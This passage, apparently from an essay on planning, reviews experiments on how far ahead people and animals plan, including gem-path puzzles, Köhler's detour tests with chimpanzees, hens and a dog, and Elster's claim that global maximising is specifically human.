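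More thinking doesn't always help people in practice either. When van Opheusden and colleagues gave players 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, they planned further ahead with more time but played no better. Based on the model, this may be because they also overlooked more features of the board.

A sensible planner should still look further ahead when a problem requires it. Eluchans and colleagues used ninety phone puzzles to test whether people do. Players had 60 seconds to collect every gem on a grid by drawing a path that visited no point twice. Always going to the nearest gem solved some puzzles, but in others it led to a dead end, and the player had to plan a path through as many as eight gems at once.

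The researchers compared the first attempts of 65 people with those of eight computer planners, which looked from one to eight gems ahead. For each group of puzzles, people best matched the planner that looked just far enough ahead to solve them, so people don't seem to plan to one fixed depth. The evidence that they looked far enough is stronger than the evidence that they looked no further, because a successful first attempt rules out planners too shallow to succeed but not necessarily deeper ones. People could also see the whole grid, so they may have noticed some dead ends at a glance instead of working through the moves.

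Shallow planning is the best use of thought only if the benefit of thinking further wouldn't justify the extra time and effort. The gem puzzles suggest that people adjust their effort in roughly this way, and the results for new games are at least compatible with it. The pruning experiment is harder to reconcile with it, because people kept ignoring what lay beyond a large loss even when this cost them money. This may be a habit that saves effort in most situations but is hard to switch off.

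### Detours by animals

The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler made the detour a standard test of animal intelligence in the 1910s, while studying chimpanzees on Tenerife. He put food behind a fence, where an animal could see it but reach it only by first moving away from it. If the animal prefers to be nearer the food, this is the three-state example, with A in front of the fence, B at the end of the fence and C at the food.

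Köhler's chimpanzees had little trouble with such detours. Hens mostly ran back and forth in front of the fence, and those that got round it often did so by accident. A dog ran round the fence at once when the food was some distance beyond it, but when the food was just behind it, she stayed where she was and pushed her nose against the fence.

The dog could evidently find the way round, since she had just done so, but she seems to have been unable to turn away from food so close to her nose. A failed detour may therefore show poor inhibition rather than an inability to plan. Later researchers have used detours to measure inhibition. They teach an animal to take food from the open end of an opaque tube, then replace the tube with a transparent one. The animal already knows the route, but now it can see the food and has to resist reaching straight for it.

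Such an impulse can be very strong. Huys and colleagues mention experiments in which pigeons keep pecking a light that signals food, even when every peck cancels the food.

Success doesn't prove planning either. An animal that has often found food after reaching the end of other barriers may come to value the end of a fence for its own sake. It then goes there without predicting anything, just as a greedy agent with a good value function goes from A to B. An animal that follows any barrier until it ends will also get round, and one that runs about at random will eventually get round too.

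Better evidence of planning would come from an animal that chose the shorter of two unfamiliar routes on its first attempt, or changed its route as soon as someone blocked the usual one. A learned liking for the end of the fence wouldn't explain either behavior.

Van Opheusden and colleagues cite more direct evidence of planning from other experiments. Some cells in an animal's brain normally fire when the animal is in a particular place. When the animal stops at a point where it must choose a route, some of these cells fire as if it were already moving along one of them. The researchers also cite evidence of planning from rodents in tasks with two successive choices.

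### Elster's claim about people

Elster calls the capacity for global maximising specifically human, but he is contrasting humans with natural selection and says little about what an individual animal can work out. He also denies that the gap between animals and humans is unbridgeable, because he thinks the human capacity evolved by natural selection.

The experiments confirm that people have this capacity. They accept losses to reach larger gains in the task with the boxes, and they solve gem puzzles that a greedy planner fails to solve. The experiments give less support to Elster's further claim that we may presume people reach a global maximum unless something prevents them. Nobody reached it in the 1986 experiment, and only a quarter of the people given the strongest hint came close.

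Elster could reply that his presumption only requires these failures to have explanations, and that they do. The later effects were hard to notice, the subjects' memories were limited, or a large loss stopped them from looking further. But such conditions are common outside the laboratory. Overwork damages family life slowly, and many worthwhile changes begin with a large loss. Under these conditions, it is safer to expect a person to stop short of the best result than to reach it.

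People also have help in daily life that they didn't have in the experiments. Herrnstein and colleagues suggest that customs such as fixed working hours and three meals a day exist partly to keep people from choosing badly. Someone who keeps to such a custom may get the benefits of a long-term plan without having made one, so a good result is weak evidence that the person found it by planning.

If the studies of rodents are right, people aren't the only animals that plan a few steps ahead, but perhaps only people take very long detours. The investors in Elster's example may go without for many years before they gain, while an animal that walks round a fence is further from its food for only a few seconds.
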